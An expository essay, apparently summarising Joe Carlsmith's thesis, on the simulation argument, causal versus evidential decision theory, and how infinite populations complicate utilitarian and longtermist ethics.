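| | You are a sim | Most early-seeming people are sims | Bostrom's computing estimates are right | The stars are real |
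|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 20% | 99% | 100% |
| Accept that you may be one of the sims | 20% | 20% | 99% | 80% |
| Deny that there are many sims | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Also doubt the computing estimates | 36% | 16% | 80% | 64% |
| Keep your old credences about what follows if you are a non-sim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

He doesn't settle on one. Denying that there are many sims seems dogmatic to him, rather like a scientist at the button deciding that it must be broken.

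The last row reflects an argument in Thomas (2021), *Simulation Expectation*. Thomas agrees that we have little reason to be confident that sims outnumber non-sims, since a sim would know almost nothing about the population outside the simulation. Thomas instead uses the ratio of sims to non-sims you should expect *if you are a non-sim*. In that case, our science describes the real world, and there is at least a small chance that our descendants will run an enormous number of simulations. Under conditions much like Carlsmith's, Thomas proves that the odds of being a sim rather than a non-sim must be at least as high as this expected ratio.

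Let *c* be your total credence in being a non-sim. Suppose you think that, if you are a non-sim, there is a 99% chance that there are no sims and a 1% chance that there are a billion sims for every non-sim. Your credence in being a non-sim in a world with sims is then 0.01*c*. Your credence in being a sim in that world has to be a billion times as high, or 10⁷ × *c*. Since no credence can exceed one, *c* must be below one in ten million.

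Carlsmith finds this too strong. He imagines a world where simulations look impossibly expensive, everyone thinks running them would be a moral horror, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. The best forecasters, who all assume they are non-sims, still see a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will run a billion billion ancestor simulations. By Thomas's reasoning, the odds are then at least a billion to one that you are a sim.

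Carlsmith replies that the forecasters' figure, like the 1% in the first example, comes from people who haven't yet taken simulation arguments into account. They already have to revise something because of the limit on credence, and they can revise that figure. They could keep 99% credence on being non-sims in a world without sims, and move almost all of the other 1% to being sims. Their credence on being non-sims in the crowded world would then be about one in a hundred billion. The expected ratio if they are non-sims falls from ten million to about 0.01, so Thomas's theorem no longer implies that they are probably sims.

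These credences are consistent, but they have the awkward implication that if you learned you were a non-sim, you would have to be almost certain that your descendants would never run many simulations, even if simulations looked easy to run and popular. Thomas chose the ratio for non-sims because facts about computing seem relevant to it. Carlsmith admits that it is equally natural to expect a high ratio for non-sims and to want to keep some credence in being one, and he doesn't know which to give up.

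Carlsmith also has more general doubts about the argument. Nobody can split their credence equally among infinitely many people, so it is unclear how the argument works if the universe is infinite. Similar reasoning seems to show that we are probably Boltzmann brains, observers that form from random fluctuations and mostly fall apart a moment later. Carlsmith is sure that he isn't one, so he suspects that something may be wrong with both arguments.

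Whether we are sims matters in practice to longtermists because a sim's world probably has a smaller future. Carlsmith's provisional policy is to act as if he were a non-sim, since a non-sim at our stage can affect much more. He also doesn't want people at pivotal moments to conclude that such moments must be simulated. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a nuclear missile warning to be a false alarm. But if we have copies in simulations who act as we do, a good policy must account for their choices, and decision theorists disagree about how.

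### The perfect twin

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best effects, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule in the puppy case, you choose the act you would most like to learn you had chosen. The two rules usually lead to the same choice, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, rejects CDT because of a case where they lead to different ones.

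Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it far away, and gives both of you the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for yourself. Under causal decision theory (CDT) you should keep the thousand, because you can't change what the copy does, but under evidential decision theory (EDT) you should send the million, because sending it would mean that the copy sends you a million too.

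A causal theorist can defend keeping the money by considering each choice the copy might make. If the copy sends, you get $1,001,000 by keeping and $1,000,000 by sending. If the copy keeps, you get $1,000 by keeping and nothing by sending. You are $1,000 better off by keeping in both cases, and a friend who could see the copy's choice would tell you so. Programs that send do end up richer, but only because their twins also send, and each could still have had another $1,000 by keeping.

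Carlsmith replies that two of those four outcomes can't happen. Barring a malfunction, the programs will do the same thing, so the only possible results are a million each or a thousand each. If you want a message to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you can write it on your own whiteboard. He calls this a kind of non-causal control, which is what acausal influence means here. He adds that CDT relies on expectations you shouldn't have. If you start out 99% sure that the copy will keep the money, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for sending and $11,000 for keeping, even though you know that sending would bring you a million.

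Carlsmith is much less sure what should replace CDT. He leans slightly towards EDT, but a case called XOR blackmail troubles him. In this case, termites would do $1 million of damage to your house. An accurate predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay her $1,000 on reading it. Once you have the letter, paying means that you have no termites, so under EDT you should pay. But a habit of paying doesn't keep termites away and only brings you more letters.

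Under another family of theories, you should follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to beforehand. You would have committed to ignoring the letters and to sending your twin the million. But these theories can also require you to give up money when you are already certain you will get nothing for it. Nobody has settled how far back "beforehand" is, or what you are supposed to have known then. Carlsmith leaves open both this approach and some improved form of EDT.

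It is unclear how much acausal influence people actually have. If you vote partly because your choice is evidence about how others will vote, that choice is evidence mainly about the few people who reason in the same odd way. Accurate simulations of our time would be closer to the twin case, since each might contain someone almost exactly like you facing the same decision.

### One original and a thousand sims

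Suppose there is one original person and 1,000 sims. They all make the same choices, and none of them can tell which one they are. The simulators will switch off the sims' worlds within a few decades, so work on the far future does an amount of good *V* if the original does it and none if a sim does. Helping people nearby does a smaller amount of good, *v*, whether the original or a sim does it.

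If you follow CDT, you count only the effects of your own act. Your chance of being the original is 1/1,001, so work on the far future is worth *V*/1,001 in expectation, while helping people nearby is worth *v*. If you follow EDT, you consider what happens when all 1,001 of you make the same choice. Work on the far future then achieves the full *V*, through the original, while helping people nearby achieves 1,001*v*. These totals are the same whoever you are, so you don't discount them further for not knowing which one you are. The ratio of far-future to near-term value is *V*/(1,001*v*) under both theories. If *V* is ten billion times *v*, the far future is about ten million times as important.

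Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, found the same agreement in a more detailed model. One of the two calculations combines CDT with self-sampling among humans who seem to live on Earth before anyone settles space. The other treats you as all your copies at once, which here amounts to EDT. Both give a ratio of far-future to near-term value of

*TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*).

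*E* is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and *N* is the amount in an average civilization's future. *F* is the fraction of that future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at our stage. *T* is how much more it matters to affect a unit of future experience than a present one, and *D* is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence.

Without simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows with the size of the future. If *F* is much larger than *E*/*N*, the ratio is roughly *TD*/*F*, and a larger future no longer raises it. A civilization with a thousand times the computing power runs a thousand times as many simulations, which cancels the extra value, much as SSA cancels the value of a larger population.

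The far future may still matter more than the near term. Tomasik guesses that *T* is 10⁴, *D* is 10⁻³ and *F* is 10⁻⁶, which would make the far future about ten million times as important. These figures are very rough. Tomasik says that *F* could be close to one or below 10⁻¹⁵, and that *T* could be close to one if most simulations are for research. With *T* at one, *F* at 10⁻³ and *D* unchanged, the near term and the far future would be equally important.

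The result also depends on what the simulations are like. If they run for a very long time, work on the far future does good inside them too. If they contain only you and a few others, or if simulated people aren't conscious, your copies have hardly anyone nearby to help.

CDT and EDT no longer agree if you are unsure whether the sims exist. Suppose there is an even chance of 1,000 sims or none. A causal theorist who sticks to those odds has about a 50% chance of being the original, so work on the far future loses only half its value. Under EDT, helping nearby is worth 501*v* on average, so the far future's advantage is 501 times smaller than *V*/*v* instead of twice as small. (A causal theorist who accepts SIA also gets 501, because SIA shifts credence towards the world with the sims.)

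A common defence of longtermism holds that any reasonable chance of being a non-sim is enough to restore the far future's overwhelming importance. Tomasik answers that this works only for people who ignore what their copies do. Everyone else would still have to count the near-term good that their copies would do. If the chance that such simulations exist were only 1%, Tomasik's estimate of the far future's advantage would rise from ten million to roughly a billion, still far below what Bostrom's numbers imply when nobody counts the sims.

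## Ethics when the number of people is infinite

Someone who follows EDT and has 1,000 simulated copies counts the good they do nearby about 1,000 times. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many people like them, they count it infinitely many times. The third chapter of the thesis is about what happens to ethics when one choice can affect infinitely many people.

Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. One is causal and would need new physics, because the speed of light and the eventual running down of the universe seem to confine our effects to a finite region. With it, our descendants might build computers that complete infinitely many steps, or create universes that last forever. The other is acausal. It requires only a decision theory such as EDT and an infinite universe, which many cosmologists take seriously. Suppose you can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family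 holiday. If infinitely many people very like you face the same choice, your giving is strong evidence that they give too. Under EDT, you would be choosing between infinitely many lives and infinitely many holidays.

Carlsmith thinks the problem arises unless you are certain that both stories are false. God could appear tomorrow and offer to create an infinite universe, or a philosopher could publish a decisive argument for EDT. Someone who gave these possibilities zero credence could never learn from such evidence. Any credence above zero is enough to create the problem in an expected value sum, because a tiny fraction of infinity is still infinite.

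### Paralysis and fanaticism

Bostrom (*Infinite Ethics*, 2011) points out that if the world already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, no act with finite effects can change the total. A total utilitarian would then have no reason to prevent a genocide. He calls this infinitarian paralysis, and thinks anyone who judges acts by adding up their consequences must solve it or give up the approach.

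Carlsmith considers this one of the easier problems. If everyone in an infinite world has a welfare of 1 and you raise ten people to 2, you have added 10 units of welfare, whatever the total is. Bostrom objects that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it doesn't help us choose between acts with infinite effects. Carlsmith answers the first objection by saying he is content with helping people. He accepts the second, but replies that nobody knew how to make those choices anyway.

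Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous or infinite payoff outweigh everything else. In Carlsmith's example, everyone is miserable and you can press one of two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button could create a utopia that never ends, but with a probability of only one in Graham's number, which has far more digits than the Milky Way could store. Red has the higher expected value, and still would if pressing it also killed a trillion children.

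People who worry about tiny chances of very large finite payoffs can at least hope never to face such extreme odds. With infinite payoffs, any chance above zero raises the problem, and few people can be completely certain that, say, Catholic teaching about heaven is false. Carlsmith finds this troubling, but thinks utilitarians who already accept fanaticism about finite payoffs can accept it here for much the same reasons. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, guesses that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand. Gambling on an infinite payoff might be the better option, but we might be allowed to turn it down.

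### Helping people and treating them alike

Carlsmith thinks the harder problems come from comparing infinite worlds with each other. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, negative numbers included, and the same people exist in worlds A and B. Their welfare is as follows:

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
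| World B | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

World B is better for person 0 and worse for nobody. According to the Pareto principle, that makes B better.

Each person *n* in A can be paired with person *n* − 1 in B, who has the same welfare. For example, person 1 in A and person 0 in B both have a welfare of 1, while person 0 in A and person −1 in B both have 0. Everyone in both worlds has exactly one partner. According to the principle of Anonymity, two worlds that match in this way are equally good, because it shouldn't matter *who* has which level of welfare. So B is both better than A and equally good, which is a contradiction. This couldn't happen with finitely many people, because B would have one more happy person than A and the pairing would fail.

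*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) gives a short general proof and credits the result to Van Liedekerke (1995). Carlsmith adapts Van Liedekerke's example and uses a weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when infinitely many people are better off. In one world every fourth person has a good life, and in the other every second person does. The second world is better for infinitely many people, but you can still pair each happy person in one world with a happy person in the other, and do the same for the unhappy. The weaker principle therefore doesn't avoid the conflict.

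Anonymity can conflict with the idea that a gain for everyone is an improvement. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Hamkins and Montero, there is one person for every integer, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, person 3 has 4, person 4 has 5, and so on in both directions. This is the old pattern shifted by one place, so Anonymity implies that nothing has improved. It also implies that lowering everyone's welfare by a million would do no harm.

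Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) work out when this last conflict arises for numerical measures of a world's value in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. An impartial measure can rise whenever everyone gains if and only if the possible welfare levels don't contain a sequence ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers, with no highest or lowest level. For example, if welfare came in whole units and couldn't fall below zero, you could judge a world by its worst-off person. But any continuous range of welfare levels, even from 0 to 1, contains such a sequence and so rules out such a measure. Judging by the worst-off person also misses the gain in world B, since the lowest welfare is 0 in both worlds.

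Carlsmith would give up Anonymity because it implies that adding infinitely many suffering people to a world that already has infinitely many does no harm, which he finds horrible. But he admits that giving it up has a serious drawback. A world of entirely different people, with one at each whole-number level of welfare, seems as good as Hamkins and Montero's world before the gain, and also as good as that world after it. Both judgments can't be true if the gain made that world better.

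Goodman and Lederman replace Anonymity with the weaker rule that shuffling the people in two worlds *in the same way* never changes how the worlds compare. This is consistent with Pareto, but some pairs of worlds then can't be ranked. Suppose only the odd-numbered people are happy in one world and only the even-numbered people are happy in another. Neither world can be better, because swapping the two groups in both worlds would reverse the ranking, which the rule forbids. They can't be equally good either. If they were, making one odd-numbered person unhappy would leave the odd world worse than the even one. But the odd world would still have infinitely many happy people, so swapping them with the even-numbered people would reverse that ranking too.

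For worlds with finitely many different welfare levels, Goodman and Lederman identify the rule that ranks the most pairs of worlds while satisfying their conditions, including a further condition about mixing worlds together. The rule adds up the differences in welfare person by person, and ranks two worlds only if the order of addition doesn't matter. It makes B better than A by 1. It can't rank two worlds when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, and neither can any other rule that meets the conditions.

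How we rank infinite worlds can also depend on whether we compare them day by day or person by person. In one example, an endless line of immortal people all start out happy, and each day the next person in line becomes sad forever. On any day only finitely many people are sad, but each person is happy for a finite time and sad for an infinite one. If we swap happiness and sadness, the new world is worse on every day but better for every person. Carlsmith prefers the new world because he thinks people matter more fundamentally than times.

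### From rankings to gambles

Even with a complete ranking of worlds, we wouldn't know how to act when outcomes are uncertain. If heaven is better than an ordinary world and hell is worse, whether to choose a 50% chance of heaven and a 50% chance of hell over the ordinary world depends on how much better heaven is and how much worse hell is. Carlsmith considers six ways to make such choices and rejects them all.

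When the number of people is infinite, total welfare can't show that a world where everyone has 2 is better than a world where everyone has 1, because both totals are infinite. If infinitely many people have 2 and infinitely many have −1, the total depends on the order in which you count them. Alternating between them gives positive infinity, but counting three of the −1s after each 2 gives negative infinity. Expected value has a similar problem, because a one in Graham's number chance of heaven has the same infinite expected value as heaven for certain.

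**Discounts** keep totals finite by giving people less weight the further along some ordering they are. Suppose first place has a weight of 1 and each later place has half the weight of the one before. Moving one person with a welfare of 1 from second place to first then adds 0.5 to the total. That gain would justify creating infinitely many people with a welfare of −1 from fourth place onwards, because their discounted welfare adds up to only −0.25.

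**Averages** don't change when you help finitely many people, and they depend on the order of counting just as totals do.

**Hyperreal numbers** include infinite numbers of different sizes. Bostrom proposed representing a world's value by a hyperreal number, given by the endless list of running totals of people's welfare, so that adding 1 to one person's welfare makes the number slightly larger. Comparing two lists requires an ultrafilter, which determines which infinite sets of places on a list count as "large". If people's welfare runs 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on, the running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. Whether this world is better than, worse than or equal to an empty one then depends on the choice of ultrafilter, and Carlsmith sees nothing ethically important in that choice.

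Ord develops the hyperreal approach further. On his theory, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number *ω*, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly twice as large. He deals with Carlsmith's objection by accepting only claims that hold for every ultrafilter. With that restriction, the theory assigns numbers to options but ranks no more of them than existing methods that compare running totals. It also requires a centre of space from which to start adding, which our universe doesn't seem to have. Ord can't see how to apply it to a collection of people in no particular order.

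With **the four-types view**, Carlsmith tries to stay as close as possible to simple utilitarianism. Worlds with infinite pleasure and finite pain are infinitely good, and worlds with infinite pain and finite pleasure are infinitely bad. Worlds with infinite amounts of both are worth zero, and finite worlds get their usual totals. On this view, you first maximise the probability of an infinitely good world minus the probability of an infinitely bad one.

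Suppose we assign zero value to any world that contains both infinite pleasure and infinite pain. A world where infinitely many people live in bliss forever, but each gets a speck of dust in their eye once, is then worth zero. So is a world where infinitely many people are tortured forever, but each licks a lollipop once. On this view, we should trade the first world for the second to gain a one in Graham's number chance of a third, which contains only a slightly happy lizard that lives forever. Carlsmith calls this horrifying. He adds that the view doesn't faithfully account for pleasure and pain. The first moments of bliss in the first world contain enough happiness to match all of the lizard's and outweigh every speck, and infinite happiness would still be left over.

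### Expanding regions of space

The remaining proposal, expansionism, uses the arrangement of people in space and time. Vallentyne and Kagan (1997) suggested starting at any point and comparing the welfare inside a steadily growing region of each world. One world is better if, wherever you start, its welfare eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount. Arntzenius (2014) extended this to gambles by using the expected welfare at each place.

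For example, suppose one gamble gives an even chance of welfare levels 1, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 2, 3, 4, … along a line of places. Its expected levels are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, …. Another gives an even chance of −1, 0, −1, 0, … or 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so its expected levels are 0, 2, 4, 8, …. When the expected levels are added up place by place, the second gamble's total starts behind but is ahead from the third place onwards, so it is the better choice.

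But expansionism's verdict can change when people are moved, even if nobody's welfare changes. Imagine an endless line of happy planets, 10 light years apart, each worth 1. Within *R* light years of a starting point there are about 2*R*/10 of them. If you pull the planets together until they are 9 light years apart, there are about 2*R*/9, which is *R*/45 more, and that difference grows without limit. Expansionism would therefore let you add a thousand planets worth −1 each in exchange for the move, because the gain exceeds the loss once *R* passes 45,000. Yet nobody benefits from the move or notices it. Carlsmith points out that pulling the planets an inch closer together would justify adding any finite number of miserable ones.

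Expansionism can also conflict with Pareto. In a case from Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis, infinitely many people live four to an island. In the Balmy world, three of the four people on each island are happy, and in the Blustery world, three of the four are sad. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher, and many people would agree. But Askell arranges the islanders so that infinitely many are happier in Blustery and nobody is less happy.

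Some gambles can't be compared in this way. Suppose there are two kinds of universe whose places don't correspond to each other. One gamble gives a 99% chance of the first kind with everyone at welfare 2 and a 1% chance of the second kind with everyone at −1. The other gamble has the same chances but swaps the two welfare levels. The first gamble looks much better, but without a way to match places you can't calculate the expected welfare at each one. Arntzenius thinks this will rarely matter in practice. Carlsmith disagrees, because our descendants might be able to create universes whose places don't correspond to each other.

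### The utilitarian dream

Carlsmith concludes that infinite ethics ends a certain utilitarian dream, in which you follow a few simple ideas wherever they lead and accept every unwelcome result because you always get more expected pleasure in return. In infinite cases, the utilitarian no longer knows what "more" means, so being willing to accept any conclusion doesn't help.

This seems right as a claim about the *appeal* of simple utilitarianism. The four-types view is still a short theory that ranks every option, but it does so only by treating bliss with a speck of dust as no better than torture with a lollipop. Someone who keeps even a weak Pareto principle can have a complete ranking that ignores swaps between finitely many people, but mathematicians have proved that no one can explicitly define such a ranking.

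But Carlsmith recognises that the argument doesn't favour utilitarianism's rivals, because everyone needs some way to choose between the speck world and the lollipop world. That choice may also require ideas that many utilitarians wanted to drop. The speck world seems better because each *person* in it has a wonderful life, which is hard to explain if only separate experiences count.

Carlsmith also thinks infinite ethics challenges the idea that a person's place in time doesn't matter. Longtermists rely on this idea when they refuse to discount future people, and expansionists give it up in one sense. But this seems to do little damage to longtermism. If you move one person from this century to a later one, a growing region eventually includes them either way, so expansionism gives no reason to prefer the earlier date. Spacing matters only when infinitely many people move. He notes that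 none of this shows that nearer people count for more.

### Ignoring what we can't affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend longtermism using the same rule of adding up differences as Goodman and Lederman. They observe that almost every proposal for infinite worlds agrees with this rule, at least for the units it prefers, such as people or places. To handle risk, they compare how likely each level of welfare is for each person under the two options. People whose chances are the same either way add nothing to the sum. If a choice changes the chances of only finitely many people, you can ignore everyone else, and the ordinary case for longtermism still applies.

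This works even for some infinite effects. On some versions of standard cosmology, Boltzmann brains will keep forming forever after the stars have died, and what we do now may alter which ones appear. But we can't predict how, so our choices don't change the chances and we can ignore the brains.

The difficulty is that longtermists want to change the long-term future. If helping humanity survive makes it more likely that our descendants will create infinite universes, it changes the chances of infinitely many people. Some of these cases are easy. Raising the probability that an infinite, happy population will exist from 50% to 51% is an improvement, and an infinitely large one, which strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney and Wilkinson concede that three others are hard:

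- You raise the probability of an infinite population in which half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have −1.
- You don't change the probability of such a population, but your choice determines which people it contains.
- You make it more likely that an infinite population will have levels alternating between 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 4, so that half the people lose and half gain.

The rule doesn't rank the options in any of these cases, which resemble what longtermists try to do. Few people would expect an infinite future to contain no bad lives, and a project to improve its institutions would probably leave some people worse off. If such cases are common, longtermists often can't say that one option is better than another. Tarsney and Wilkinson think we would then have good reason to give up the total view. Ways to avoid the problem include discounting the future, ignoring small probabilities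 or caring only about people who will exist anyway, but all of these weaken the case for longtermism. They still find the total view more plausible than these alternatives and hope that someone will find a better rule, but they admit that the worry remains until then.

They mention EDT only in a footnote, but it also causes trouble for everyday choices. If your $5,000 gift is correlated with infinitely many others, infinitely many strangers are saved and infinitely many families lose a holiday. The sum of the differences then depends on the order in which you add them, so the rule doesn't imply that you should give. Comparing regions of space would imply that you should, provided that any large region contains about as many saved lives as lost holidays, but it would also bring back the problem of the planets.

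### Does any of this change what we should do?

One could object that no real decision depends on infinite ethics. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways, the value we can affect is finite, because we can reach only a finite amount of matter, which can be in only finitely many states. They set aside the parts of the universe we can't reach because, they say, we care about what our decisions cause.

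They also propose a way to decide which tiny probabilities to ignore. A rational person should be able to learn that a possible event has happened, but the universe can hold only a limited amount of evidence. On their generous estimate, no evidence could favour a claim by more than about *e* to the power of 10¹²³ to one. If an event is so improbable that even this much evidence couldn't make it believable, they think its probability shouldn't affect decisions.

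This would rule out the red button, since a probability of one in Graham's number is far below the limit. But it wouldn't rule out a one-in-a-million credence that our descendants will create infinite universes, or any ordinary credence in EDT. Sandberg and Manheim say they can't show that such possibilities have zero probability. Their argument therefore works best for people who already accept CDT and are willing to act as if current physics were correct.

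The objection is stronger against wisdom longtermism, because Carlsmith admits that this view also looks good on finite grounds, perhaps suspiciously so. But he suggests one practical difference. A total utilitarian who values each extra galaxy equally should give up a guaranteed galaxy for a 0.00001% chance of a billion, because the gamble is worth a hundred galaxies in expectation. Someone who mainly hopes that our descendants will learn how to do infinite good might refuse, since one galaxy may be enough for that.
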